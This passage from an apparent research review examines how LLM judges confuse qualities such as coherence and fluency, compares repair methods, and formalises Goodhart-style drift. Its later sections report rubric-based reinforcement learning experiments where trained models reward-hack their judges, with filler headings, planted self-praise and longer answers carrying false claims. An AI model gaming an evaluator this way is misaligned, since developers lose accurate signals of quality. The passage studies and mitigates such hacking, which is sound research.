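| Most common score from five runs | 18.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Judge checks its own evaluation | 18.7 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| DimCheck (edits the analysis) | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

### Telling the judge to ignore other qualities

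The cheapest repair is an extra line in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues told their judges, models from 2023, to rely only on the given criterion, they saw "only slight and unstable improvements". They also tried three more elaborate prompts:

- The judge first listed the problems relevant to the criterion, then based its score on how severe they were.
- The judge gave a preliminary evaluation, checked whether it had kept to the criterion, and revised it.
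- The prompt included definitions of the other dimensions as background.

Each helped to some degree, but none had a generally significant effect.

Li and Chaturvedi's version listed the definitions of the other dimensions and told the judge not to base its evaluation on them. The average CorrGap hardly changed. On SummEval it rose slightly for all three judges, while on the short stories in Hanna it fell for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Llama. Qwen's correlation with human scores for review summaries also dropped, from 0.38 to 0.26. The results may be poor because the prompt now describes the qualities that the judge is supposed to ignore.

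Having the judge check its own work lowered the average correlation with human scores by 0.02 to 0.04 for all three judges. Taking the most common of five scores can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. It raised the correlation slightly but also raised CorrGap.

### Scoring each dimension in its own call

When a judge gives all its scores in one response, the first score can influence the next. Asking for each score in a separate call prevents this. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested separate calls on 125 of its Portuguese essays, using six of the cheaper judges to score the five competencies. Median residual halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's scores after accounting for each essay's level, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease.

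That is a large effect, but the test was small and not pre-registered. Some of the fall may also have come from how the judge's scores vary between runs. When the judge gives all five scores in one response, a run with unusually high scores can raise them all together. Separate runs vary independently, so this part of the correlation would disappear even if the judge was no better at telling the competencies apart. The halo figures also don't measure whether the separate scores were closer to human scores.

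Li and Chaturvedi's ordinary judge already used separate calls, so they tested the opposite change. They asked for all the scores at once and told the judge to keep them independent. CorrGap rose sharply for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and fell for Gemma. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because halo measures how a judge's scores relate to one another, while CorrGap compares them with people's.

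Separate calls are still a sensible default where the individual scores matter and the extra cost is acceptable. They don't solve the problem, though, since all three judges had an average CorrGap above 16 with separate calls. Each call still contains the whole text, including its spelling mistakes.

### Removing stray remarks from the analysis

DimCheck, Li and Chaturvedi's own method, edits what the judge has written. To score the relevance of a news summary, it works like this:

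1. The judge writes an analysis and a relevance score as usual.
2. An editing model, which is the same model as the judge, receives the analysis and the definitions of relevance and one other dimension, such as consistency.
3. The editing model deletes any remarks that are about consistency and not about relevance. It adds nothing. If this would delete the entire analysis, DimCheck discards the edit.
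4. The editing model repeats the process for coherence, then for fluency, each time starting from the latest version.
5. If the analysis has changed, the judge reads the text and the edited analysis and gives a new score. Otherwise the original score stands.

In one example, Llama was rating the relevance of a summary about Curaçao's football team:

| Remark in the analysis | After editing |
|---|---|
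| The summary includes important information, such as the team reaching the second qualifying round | Unchanged |
| It has inaccuracies and redundancies, such as "the holland face 2-2", which is incorrect and unclear | Only the redundancy and the lack of clarity remain |
| It leaves out the score of the first leg and the next opponent | Unchanged |
| It is badly organised and unclear | Deleted |

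Deleting the complaints about factual errors and bad organisation was right, because factual errors belong to consistency and bad organisation to coherence. The complaint about redundancy stayed because the relevance criterion penalises redundancy. The complaint about an unclear phrase also stayed, although it is arguably about fluency. The new score was 3, the same as the human score.

DimCheck reduced the average CorrGap by 10% to 15%, depending on the judge, and left the average correlation with human scores almost unchanged. It was the only method in the comparison that reduced CorrGap for all three judges. But on SummEval, CorrGap fell only from 30.0 to 27.9 for Llama, from 26.3 to 22.3 for Gemma and from 25.3 to 23.9 for Qwen, and it remained significant on all four dimensions for every judge.

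On the difficult texts, whose qualities diverged, the average correlation with human scores rose by only 0.009 to 0.014, while the gap between these texts and the others narrowed by 0.019 to 0.025. The rest of the narrowing probably comes from a slightly lower correlation on the other texts. A newer model may help as much as DimCheck does, since GPT-5.4-mini had an average CorrGap of 15.0 without it.

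Human annotators checked whether DimCheck flagged the right analyses. They saw 60 pairs, only 20 per judge. Both analyses in a pair covered the same dimension, but DimCheck had flagged only one as containing stray remarks. For each pair, three annotators chose the analysis with less unrelated evidence. The majority agreed with DimCheck in 19 of 20 pairs (95%) for Llama and 17 of 20 (85%) for each of the other two judges. Nobody checked whether DimCheck's edits removed too much or too little.

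The editing is also slow. With Llama on four graphics processors, scoring SummEval took about 20 minutes and editing the analyses took another 120. Deleting all the stray remarks in one step is simpler, but it left an average CorrGap of 15.8 across the three judges, compared with 14.8 for the full method. Li and Chaturvedi trained a smaller Llama model that did the editing in about 20 minutes on one processor, with similar results on the half of SummEval that they kept for testing.

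DimCheck can't be used with a judge that writes no analysis, and it only partly fixes the coherence problem. Deleting a remark about spelling might stop misspellings from lowering the coherence score, but if the judge never detected that the sentences were out of order, nothing in the analysis will lower the score.

### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which Li and Chaturvedi used to test CorrGap, splits a text into "atomic facts", statements with one piece of information each. The score is the share of these facts that a source supports, rather than a general rating.

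The last sentence of the bridge story, for example, contains four facts: the bridge reopened, this happened on 4 June, a bus crossed it, and the bus crossed at six in the morning. If the source gives the date as 5 June, three of the four are right and the sentence scores 0.75. Shuffling the story's sentences would hardly change its score, because most of the facts would stay the same. Only the phrase "During that time" would lose its clear meaning, so a program might extract the wrong fact from the sentence containing it.

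The method depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.
- Every fact is equally important.
- The source doesn't contradict itself.

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pairing roughly meets its assumptions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system that wrote the biographies. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported facts that Min and colleagues examined from one system were subjective statements, such as praise for an actor's achievements. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, relies on the same assumptions.

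FActScore also measures something narrow. It ignores omissions, so a text with a single true fact gets a perfect score.

### Asking yes/no questions

CheckEval, by Lee and colleagues, applies a similar idea to qualities such as fluency and coherence. After people have chosen the sub-dimensions and written the first questions, GPT-4o adds more. Some are more specific versions of existing questions, such as one about the spelling of names based on one about spelling, and others take a different angle, such as whether every sentence is complete. GPT-4o then removes any question that repeats another, strays from the dimension's definition, or could get a "yes" for a worse text. The judge answers the remaining questions in groups, because asking them one at a time made no noticeable difference in a pilot.

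All 12 judges that Lee and colleagues tested on SummEval correlated better with human scores under CheckEval than under G-Eval. The average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The gain was largest for a weak judge, Mistral-Small (0.18 to 0.45), and very small for GPT-4 Turbo (0.51 to 0.52). On the conversations in Topical-Chat, ten of the 12 improved.

These gains could come from fewer ties, so they don't show that a checklist separates the dimensions better. A checklist with 20 questions can produce 21 different scores, while a five-point scale can produce only five. Lee and colleagues also took a single answer from G-Eval for each text, apparently without the probability weighting meant to break ties.

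Li and Chaturvedi's comparison is a better test of separation. They had suitable questions for only two of their datasets:

| Judge | SummEval: ordinary CorrGap | SummEval: CheckEval | Topical-Chat: ordinary CorrGap | Topical-Chat: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3 | 22.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.3 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 14.0 |

With CheckEval, CorrGap fell on SummEval and rose on Topical-Chat. Even the improvement on SummEval is doubtful. On texts whose qualities diverged, CheckEval correlated less with human scores than the ordinary judge did in all six comparisons. The SummEval gaps shrank because the correlation fell even further on the other texts.

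A checklist can also contain a bad question. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that had to name the programming language of a short piece of code. One item on the checklist was whether the answer identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C. The task didn't require that, so a correct answer could fail that item. The judge in this example, a small Qwen model, agreed less with people when it used checklists.

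### Why small checks suit facts better than coherence

Yes/no questions avoid the subjectivity of a rating scale only when they have definite answers, as "Are all the words spelled correctly?" does. Zhou and Tan argue that the yes/no format avoids this subjectivity, but "Do the ideas flow logically?" is as subjective as a rating from 1 to 5, and spelling errors can still lead the judge to answer "no."

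FActScore probably stays closer to its target for two reasons. First, it extracts each fact from the text before checking it, so the text's style and organisation have less chance to influence the answer, whereas CheckEval's judge is given the whole text for every question. Second, FActScore's answers can be found in the source, while many of CheckEval's questions require a judgement about quality. This explanation is plausible but untested.

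Coherence is harder to divide because it depends on how the sentences relate to one another. *DecompEval* (2023) uses a separate question for each sentence. In one of its examples, a chatbot's reply mentions a concert although the conversation was about a crab feast at a stadium, and the answers show which sentence is off topic. But in the shuffled bridge story, every sentence is on topic and only the order is wrong.

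Checking each sentence against the next wouldn't be enough either. In the shuffled version, the bridge reopens in the second sentence and the council closes it in the fourth, but no two neighbouring sentences contradict each other. To catch this, a judge would have to compare every pair of sentences. Four sentences make six pairs, but 20 make 190, and some faults involve three or more sentences.

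Many of the answers would be debatable too. A news item can reasonably report that a bridge has reopened before explaining why it closed, so telling events out of order isn't always a fault.

Small checks can test some parts of coherence. A judge could look for phrases like "during that time" that refer to nothing, or put the events in order and see whether the text makes that order clear. A score built from such checks would respond to the shuffled story, but it would measure only those parts of coherence, not whether the whole text is well organised.

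### When the criterion is wrong

All these repairs take the definition of the dimension as given. One criterion for coherence, which Hu and colleagues found in an earlier paper, is whether the sentences "fit together and sound natural". Under that criterion, a clumsy sentence is legitimate evidence about coherence. A judge in a separate call would still penalise it, and DimCheck should keep a remark about it, because the remark fits the definition. CheckEval's filter would also keep a question about whether each sentence sounds natural.

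The DimCheck experiments have a milder form of this problem, because their coherence instructions for SummEval come from G-Eval and mention the article's key points. Given those instructions, the editing model could reasonably keep a complaint that a key point is missing, even though that complaint is about relevance.

A checklist at least makes it easier to find coherence questions that really measure fluency. Someone reviewing the checklist could spot a question about whether the sentences sound natural and delete it before the judge scores anything.

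## When does a confused score become Goodhart-style drift?

A judge can confuse coherence with fluency even when nothing depends on its scores, as GPT-3.5 did in the perturbation tests. Goodhart-style drift begins only when developers use the score to choose outputs, prompts or models, and so favour fluent texts. This drift can happen while the judge stays the same, so it is different from an update to the judge's model. It also differs from criteria drift, in which people change their own criteria as they see more outputs.

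### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article about the auditing of British universities.

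Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. In these examples, the goal is coherence and the measure is a judge's coherence score:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for the errors in them. The top-scoring summary out of 100 is probably more coherent than average, but it probably also had some luck, or extra credit for fluency, so it is less coherent than its score suggests.
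- Extremal: selection reaches texts unlike the ones on which anyone checked the measure. Among ordinary summaries, the fluent ones may also be the well-organised ones. The most fluent summaries possible might be strings of stock sentences that have little to do with one another.
- Causal: someone changes a feature that accompanied the goal but didn't produce it. Careful writers tend to spell correctly and put events in order, so good spelling predicts coherence. Running a spellchecker over every summary raises the scores and leaves the order as it was.
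- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. If customers compare summarising programs by their coherence scores, a company could polish its program's sentences and neglect their order.

The four forms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable because no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since statistical methods can allow for the expected error, and illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change abruptly.

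### A calculation with two qualities

A simple model shows how a judge can get worse without changing. Suppose that coherence, *C*, and fluency, *F*, both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and that their correlation is *r*. The judge's "coherence" score is mostly fluency:

*J* = 0.3*C* + 0.7*F*

The covariance of *J* and *C* is 0.3 + 0.7*r*. The variance of *J* is 0.3² + 0.7² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × *r*, or 0.58 + 0.42*r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, of which *C*'s is 1, gives

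corr(*J*, *C*) = (0.3 + 0.7*r*) / √(0.58 + 0.42*r*)

When *r* is 0.8, the judge's score has a correlation of 0.90 with coherence and would pass almost any validation. The correlation falls to 0.39 when *r* is 0 and to 0.13 when *r* is −0.3. The judge uses the same formula each time, and only the texts differ.

Selection itself can lower *r*. Suppose *r* starts at 0.8 and a developer keeps only the 10% of texts with the highest *J*. Among these, *r* is about 0.26, and the judge's correlation with coherence falls from 0.90 to 0.64. Many of the discarded texts were low in both coherence and fluency, which accounted for part of the original correlation between the two. Any imperfect judge loses some correlation this way because the remaining texts differ less.

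*r* also depends on the mix of systems. A program that copies whole sentences from an article may produce fluent but disjointed text, while a small model that writes its own sentences may order them well but make grammatical errors. In a collection with many texts of both kinds, *r* could be negative.

Now suppose the developer generates 16 outputs for each request and keeps the one with the highest *J*. The highest of 16 random values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each quality therefore rises by 1.77 times its correlation with *J*:

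| *r* | Judge's correlation with coherence | Rise in coherence | Rise in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| −0.6 | −0.21 | −0.37 | 1.60 |

A judge that measured only coherence would raise coherence by 1.77 in every row. When *r* is 0, this judge improves fluency more than twice as much as coherence. When *r* is below −0.43, 0.3 + 0.7*r* is negative, and choosing by the coherence score gives less coherent outputs than choosing at random. The developer can't see any of this from *J*, because *J* rises by 1.77 of its own standard deviations whatever the value of *r*.

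In this model, stronger selection is wasteful but not necessarily harmful. If *r* stays at 0 and the developer picks the best of 1,000 outputs instead of 16, coherence rises by 1.28 and fluency by 2.98. Stronger selection would start to reduce coherence only if something else changed, such as *r* or the kind of errors the judge makes.

### When more selection does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the errors affect the result. In their model, a measure *M* is the sum of the goal *G* and an error ξ:

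*M* = *G* + ξ

They then look only at the candidates with the highest *M* and make that group smaller and smaller. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation of *M* eventually stops improving *G*. Under the strong form, it makes *G* worse.

Which form applies depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme values are:

| Goal | Errors | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
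|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps improving, but more and more slowly compared with the measure's early promise |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It improves, then stops (weak form) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | It improves, then falls back to where it began (strong form) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps improving, and the measure becomes an excellent guide |

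The two-quality example with *r* = 0 belongs in the top row. Dividing *J* by 0.3 gives *C* + 2.33*F*, so the error is the fluency term, which is normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect in this case "very weak" because the correlation among the top candidates approaches zero extremely slowly.

Under a power law, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a text's score is its quality, from 0 to 1, plus an error, and a developer accepts only texts that score at least 10. A perfect text then needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless one needs at least 10. Errors above a minimum tend to exceed it by more when the minimum is higher. With one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the average excess is two-thirds of the minimum. An accepted perfect text therefore scores 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 on average, and an accepted worthless one scores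 10 + 6.7 = 16.7. Among the accepted texts, the worst tend to have the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Picking the best of 16, roughly the top 6%, would need a correlation of about 0.998. Real judges' correlations with human coherence scores are far lower.

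This limit doesn't apply directly to an LLM judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, no error can exceed 4 points, so the errors can't follow a true power law. Most of the results also assume that the size of the error is independent of the text's quality, but a judge might make its biggest errors on the worst texts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case in which the goal gets worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalisation that doesn't need the assumption.

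The closest practical equivalent of a thick tail is a trick that earns a top score for a nearly worthless text. Such texts may be too rare to matter when a developer picks the best of 16 ordinary outputs. Training is more dangerous, because a model that finds the trick once by chance can learn to use it every time.

### Evidence from before LLM judges

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) looked for Goodhart's law on the HotpotQA leaderboard, where systems answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how closely their answers and supporting sentences match those in the dataset. Seventy-five crowd workers rated the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones.

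Schuff and colleagues then compared joint-F1 with the ratings in successive 12-month windows. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative. This is consistent with drift, but there were only ten real systems, so each window contained only a few, and only five people rated each system. The decline could also have other causes, since nobody ran a comparison in which developers ignored the leaderboard.

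*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments with reward models, which predict the preferences that a language model should satisfy. As optimisation against a reward model continued, the true reward in the experiment rose and then fell. The paper uses answer length to explain the causal form of Goodhart's law. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

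### What rises when a model trains on a rubric

Newer experiments use LLM judges in rubric-based reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the answers do not actually improve.

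Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but were not used in training.

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly accepted by the judge since the previous check that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

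For many of the wrongly accepted criteria, the judge accepted easier evidence than the criterion required. In about a fifth of cases, it accepted an answer for being on the right topic when the criterion required a specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both judges and hardly changed during training. If this holds more generally, the errors developers find before training are a good indication of which ones training will multiply.

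A more accurate judge didn't solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what improved:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
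| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues have only a correlation to support this explanation, and they ran each configuration once. The panel's ratings could also have a halo effect, where a general impression of an answer influences every rating, so the four declines may not be four separate findings. But a poor general impression can't explain all the results, because completeness went up.

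A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out important qualities. This problem is partly different from confusing coherence with fluency.

### Tidy answers with less in them

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to coherence in *Rubric Dropout*, because their training rubrics often contained general criteria such as "well-organized" and "uses clear language". They point out that a model could satisfy "well-organized" by starting every answer with a neat bulleted summary, regardless of what followed.

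In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

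Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria for structure but added little content. This resembles what happens when a coherence score rewards the appearance of organisation. But all the late science answers also reached the maximum length, so Claude's scores may have fallen partly because the answers were cut off. A fixed bias in Claude couldn't explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could.

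Yang, Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question still faced the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is missing. These are Claude's average scores for the largest model between steps 400 and 600:

| Training method | Medical | Science |
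|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% left out | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% left out | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The peak scores were similar, so the benefit was mainly a slower decline. Even with half the criteria missing, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Leaving out similar criteria as a group worked better than leaving them out separately. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being absent, both are absent only 25% of the time, and the trick still raises the score the rest of the time. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most gave worse results than making no change.

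This method would probably be less useful against a judge that rewards fluency under every criterion, because the criteria left after removing some would still reward it.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. Their reward was

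reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each bias on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions.

In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The other two runs showed no hacking, perhaps because the feature was so rare in the model's answers that training rarely rewarded it.

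The model exploited a bias sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. These are the results for general instructions:

| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
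|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The health questions showed the same pattern, with hacking beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 460. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is worrying for coherence scores. Fluent texts tend to be coherent too, so a model trained on a judge that over-rewards fluency might learn early to raise its score by writing more fluently. This would also be hard to notice at first, because coherence could be improving along with fluency.

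The planted biases lowered the model's score on a separate test of instruction following. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with one. This comparison is the best evidence here that a flaw in the judge caused the decline, because the bias was the only intended difference between the runs.

None of these three training experiments separates coherence from fluency. They show that training can raise a judge's score while other measures of quality fall, and that scores rise most on the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. They don't show that training on a coherence score raises fluency without improving coherence, although the perturbation tests and the two-quality model make that a reasonable prediction.

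### Why the score doesn't reveal the drift

The training score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or very near the end, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. They propose an alternative that needs no other judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how likely it was to write those answers with the rubric and without it. When the two probabilities stop getting closer, training has probably stopped helping. In each run, this signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher.

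A second LLM judge can also fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, Wang and colleagues' self-praising model scored 10.5 after training on general instructions, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for the same habits that the training had rewarded.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an extreme example from document search. If we define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, BM25 gets a perfect score. Using several judges or varying their prompts doesn't remove this circularity, because developers can build any part of the evaluator into the system too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a useful check on GPT-4o-mini partly because it was too expensive to use for training. If developers started training on Claude's scores too, they would need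 another measure to tell whether the answers were still improving.

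## What changes when a machine also writes the criteria?

The repairs to scoring assume a written definition, so anyone can compare the judge's behaviour with it. Some pipelines also let a model write the criteria. G-Eval delegates the least, since people define coherence and the model only adds steps for scoring it. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has a model write five new criteria for every request. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses software to propose criteria, choose among them and weight them to match people's overall ratings.

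### Steps written from a human definition

To measure what G-Eval's generated steps do to the scores, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran GPT-3.5 on SummEval with and without them. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Dimension | Without generated steps | With generated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 |
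| Consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The steps helped most with coherence, perhaps partly because one of them is to check coverage of the key points. Coverage belongs to relevance, but summaries that cover the key points also tend to be well organised. The correlation for fluency fell, even though the steps there are only to read the summary, evaluate its fluency and give a rating, which adds nothing for the judge to look for.

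The generated steps also mattered less than having the judge write an analysis before its score. With the analysis and no generated steps, GPT-3.5's correlation for coherence rose to 0.635.

The part of the prompt that people write can also change what a score means. SummEval's raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, but the fluency prompt released with G-Eval uses a scale from 1 to 3 and describes fluency quite differently. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human scores when the judge wrote an analysis first. They suspect that writing an analysis makes the judge follow the criterion more closely. If so, it takes a judge with the wrong criterion further from people who used the right one. The wording may well have lowered the correlation more than the scale did, since a shorter scale loses some detail but correlations don't depend on units.

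### New criteria for every request

WritingBench has 1,239 writing requests in 100 categories, from patents to poetry. For each request, a model writes five criteria. Each criterion has a name, a description and an explanation of what earns a score in each two-point band, from 1–2 to 9–10. The judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the overall score is the average.

The prompt for writing the criteria mentions "relevance, coherence, depth, specificity, and adherence to the query context" but doesn't define any of them. "Coherence" could therefore mean the order of activities when the request is for a lesson plan, and a consistent tone when it is for an advertisement. Averaging the coherence scores across these requests would mix two qualities under one label. The criteria can also overlap, so that a quality such as polished prose counts more than once.

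To validate the method, five trained annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 requests and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the judges' agreement with them:

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts, the same for all requests | 69% | 65% |
| Written by experts, one set per domain | 40% | 59% |
| Generated for each request | 79% | 87% |

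This is good evidence that criteria suited to the request help a judge choose the answer that people prefer. It doesn't show that the five scores measure what their names suggest, because the annotators only chose the better answer overall. Five criteria that all measured polish could do equally well if the annotators liked polished answers. Wu and colleagues blame the result for the domain criteria on the variety of the requests, but one set of criteria for all domains should be affected even more by that variety, so the domain criteria may have been poor.

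Wu and colleagues' second argument for their criteria is that they can pick out good training data. A judge used generated criteria to select the better half of 24,000 examples. Two small models trained on that half both scored 8.49 out of 10 on WritingBench, while the same models trained on all the examples scored 8.46 and 8.45. So half the data was enough, but the gain is too small to show that the criteria found the better half.

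### Choosing criteria by regression

AutoMetrics is for developers who have some ratings of their system's output, such as thumbs up or down, and don't know what the ratings depend on. It has four steps:

1. Generate: a model writes ten single criteria and five rubrics. Two more judges, one with worked examples and one with an optimised prompt, bring the total to 17 candidates.
2. Retrieve: the software adds a bank of 48 published metrics, each with a description of its purpose and limits. A search then narrows the pool to the 30 most relevant candidates.
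3. Regress: all 30 score the rated outputs, and a regression keeps the five that best predict the ratings. It then drops any generated criterion with a negative weight.
4. Report: the developer receives a list of the surviving metrics and their weights.

The regression method is partial least squares. Let *X* be the table of standardised scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and let *y* be the human ratings. The method looks for the set of weights *w*, with a total length of 1, that maximises

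cov(*Xw*, *y*)²

In the version that Ryan and colleagues describe, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

These are the Kendall correlations with human ratings when Qwen3-32B did the judging:

| Ratings of | Ordinary LLM judge | Best other method | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
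| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completions | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics scored highest on all five tasks, though most of its leads were small. Ryan and colleagues report a gain of up to 33.4% over an ordinary judge, which they attribute to the product-description task. Their table gives correlations of 0.382 for AutoMetrics and 0.272 for the judge, a gain of about 40%, and the judge's figure has a margin of error of ±0.13. The method can also fail, as it did on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where its correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary judge.

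On the three datasets that were large enough to test, accuracy levelled off at about 80 ratings. The method therefore needs few ratings, but 80 is a small number for choosing among 30 candidate metrics. With 80 ratings, a useless metric will typically have a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, by chance. The strongest correlation among 30 unrelated, useless metrics would be about 0.26. With the 37 ratings available for travel plans, it would be about 0.38.

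Something like this may have happened in the experiments. On a development set of travel plans, adding the bank of published metrics to the generated criteria lowered the correlation from 0.433 to 0.329. Ryan and colleagues suspect that chance correlations caused the drop, so AutoMetrics leaves out the bank by default when a developer has fewer than 80 ratings.

### A good predictor under the wrong name

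More ratings would reveal which metrics correlate with them only by chance, but not which ones are misnamed. Suppose a generated criterion called "logical flow" actually measures spelling. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.4 because users tend to give a thumbs up to well-spelled texts. A second criterion does measure the order of ideas, but its correlation is only 0.3 because users read quickly.

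The regression doesn't use the criteria's names, so it gives "logical flow" the larger weight, and the developer concludes that users care most about logic. Removing the criterion could make the predictions worse, because it does predict the ratings. If three criteria follow spelling under different names, this form of regression gives each of them a substantial weight, so the same spelling signal counts several times.

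Ryan and colleagues consider three kinds of validity:

- Content validity is whether a metric represents the quality it is supposed to measure. They regard this as hard to quantify, so they publish each metric's description and the judge's reasoning for users to inspect.
- Criterion validity is agreement with a reference standard, here the correlation with human ratings.
- Construct validity is whether the metric captures an abstract quality. They test it by damaging outputs and counting how often the score falls (sensitivity), then making harmless edits and measuring how little the score moves (stability).

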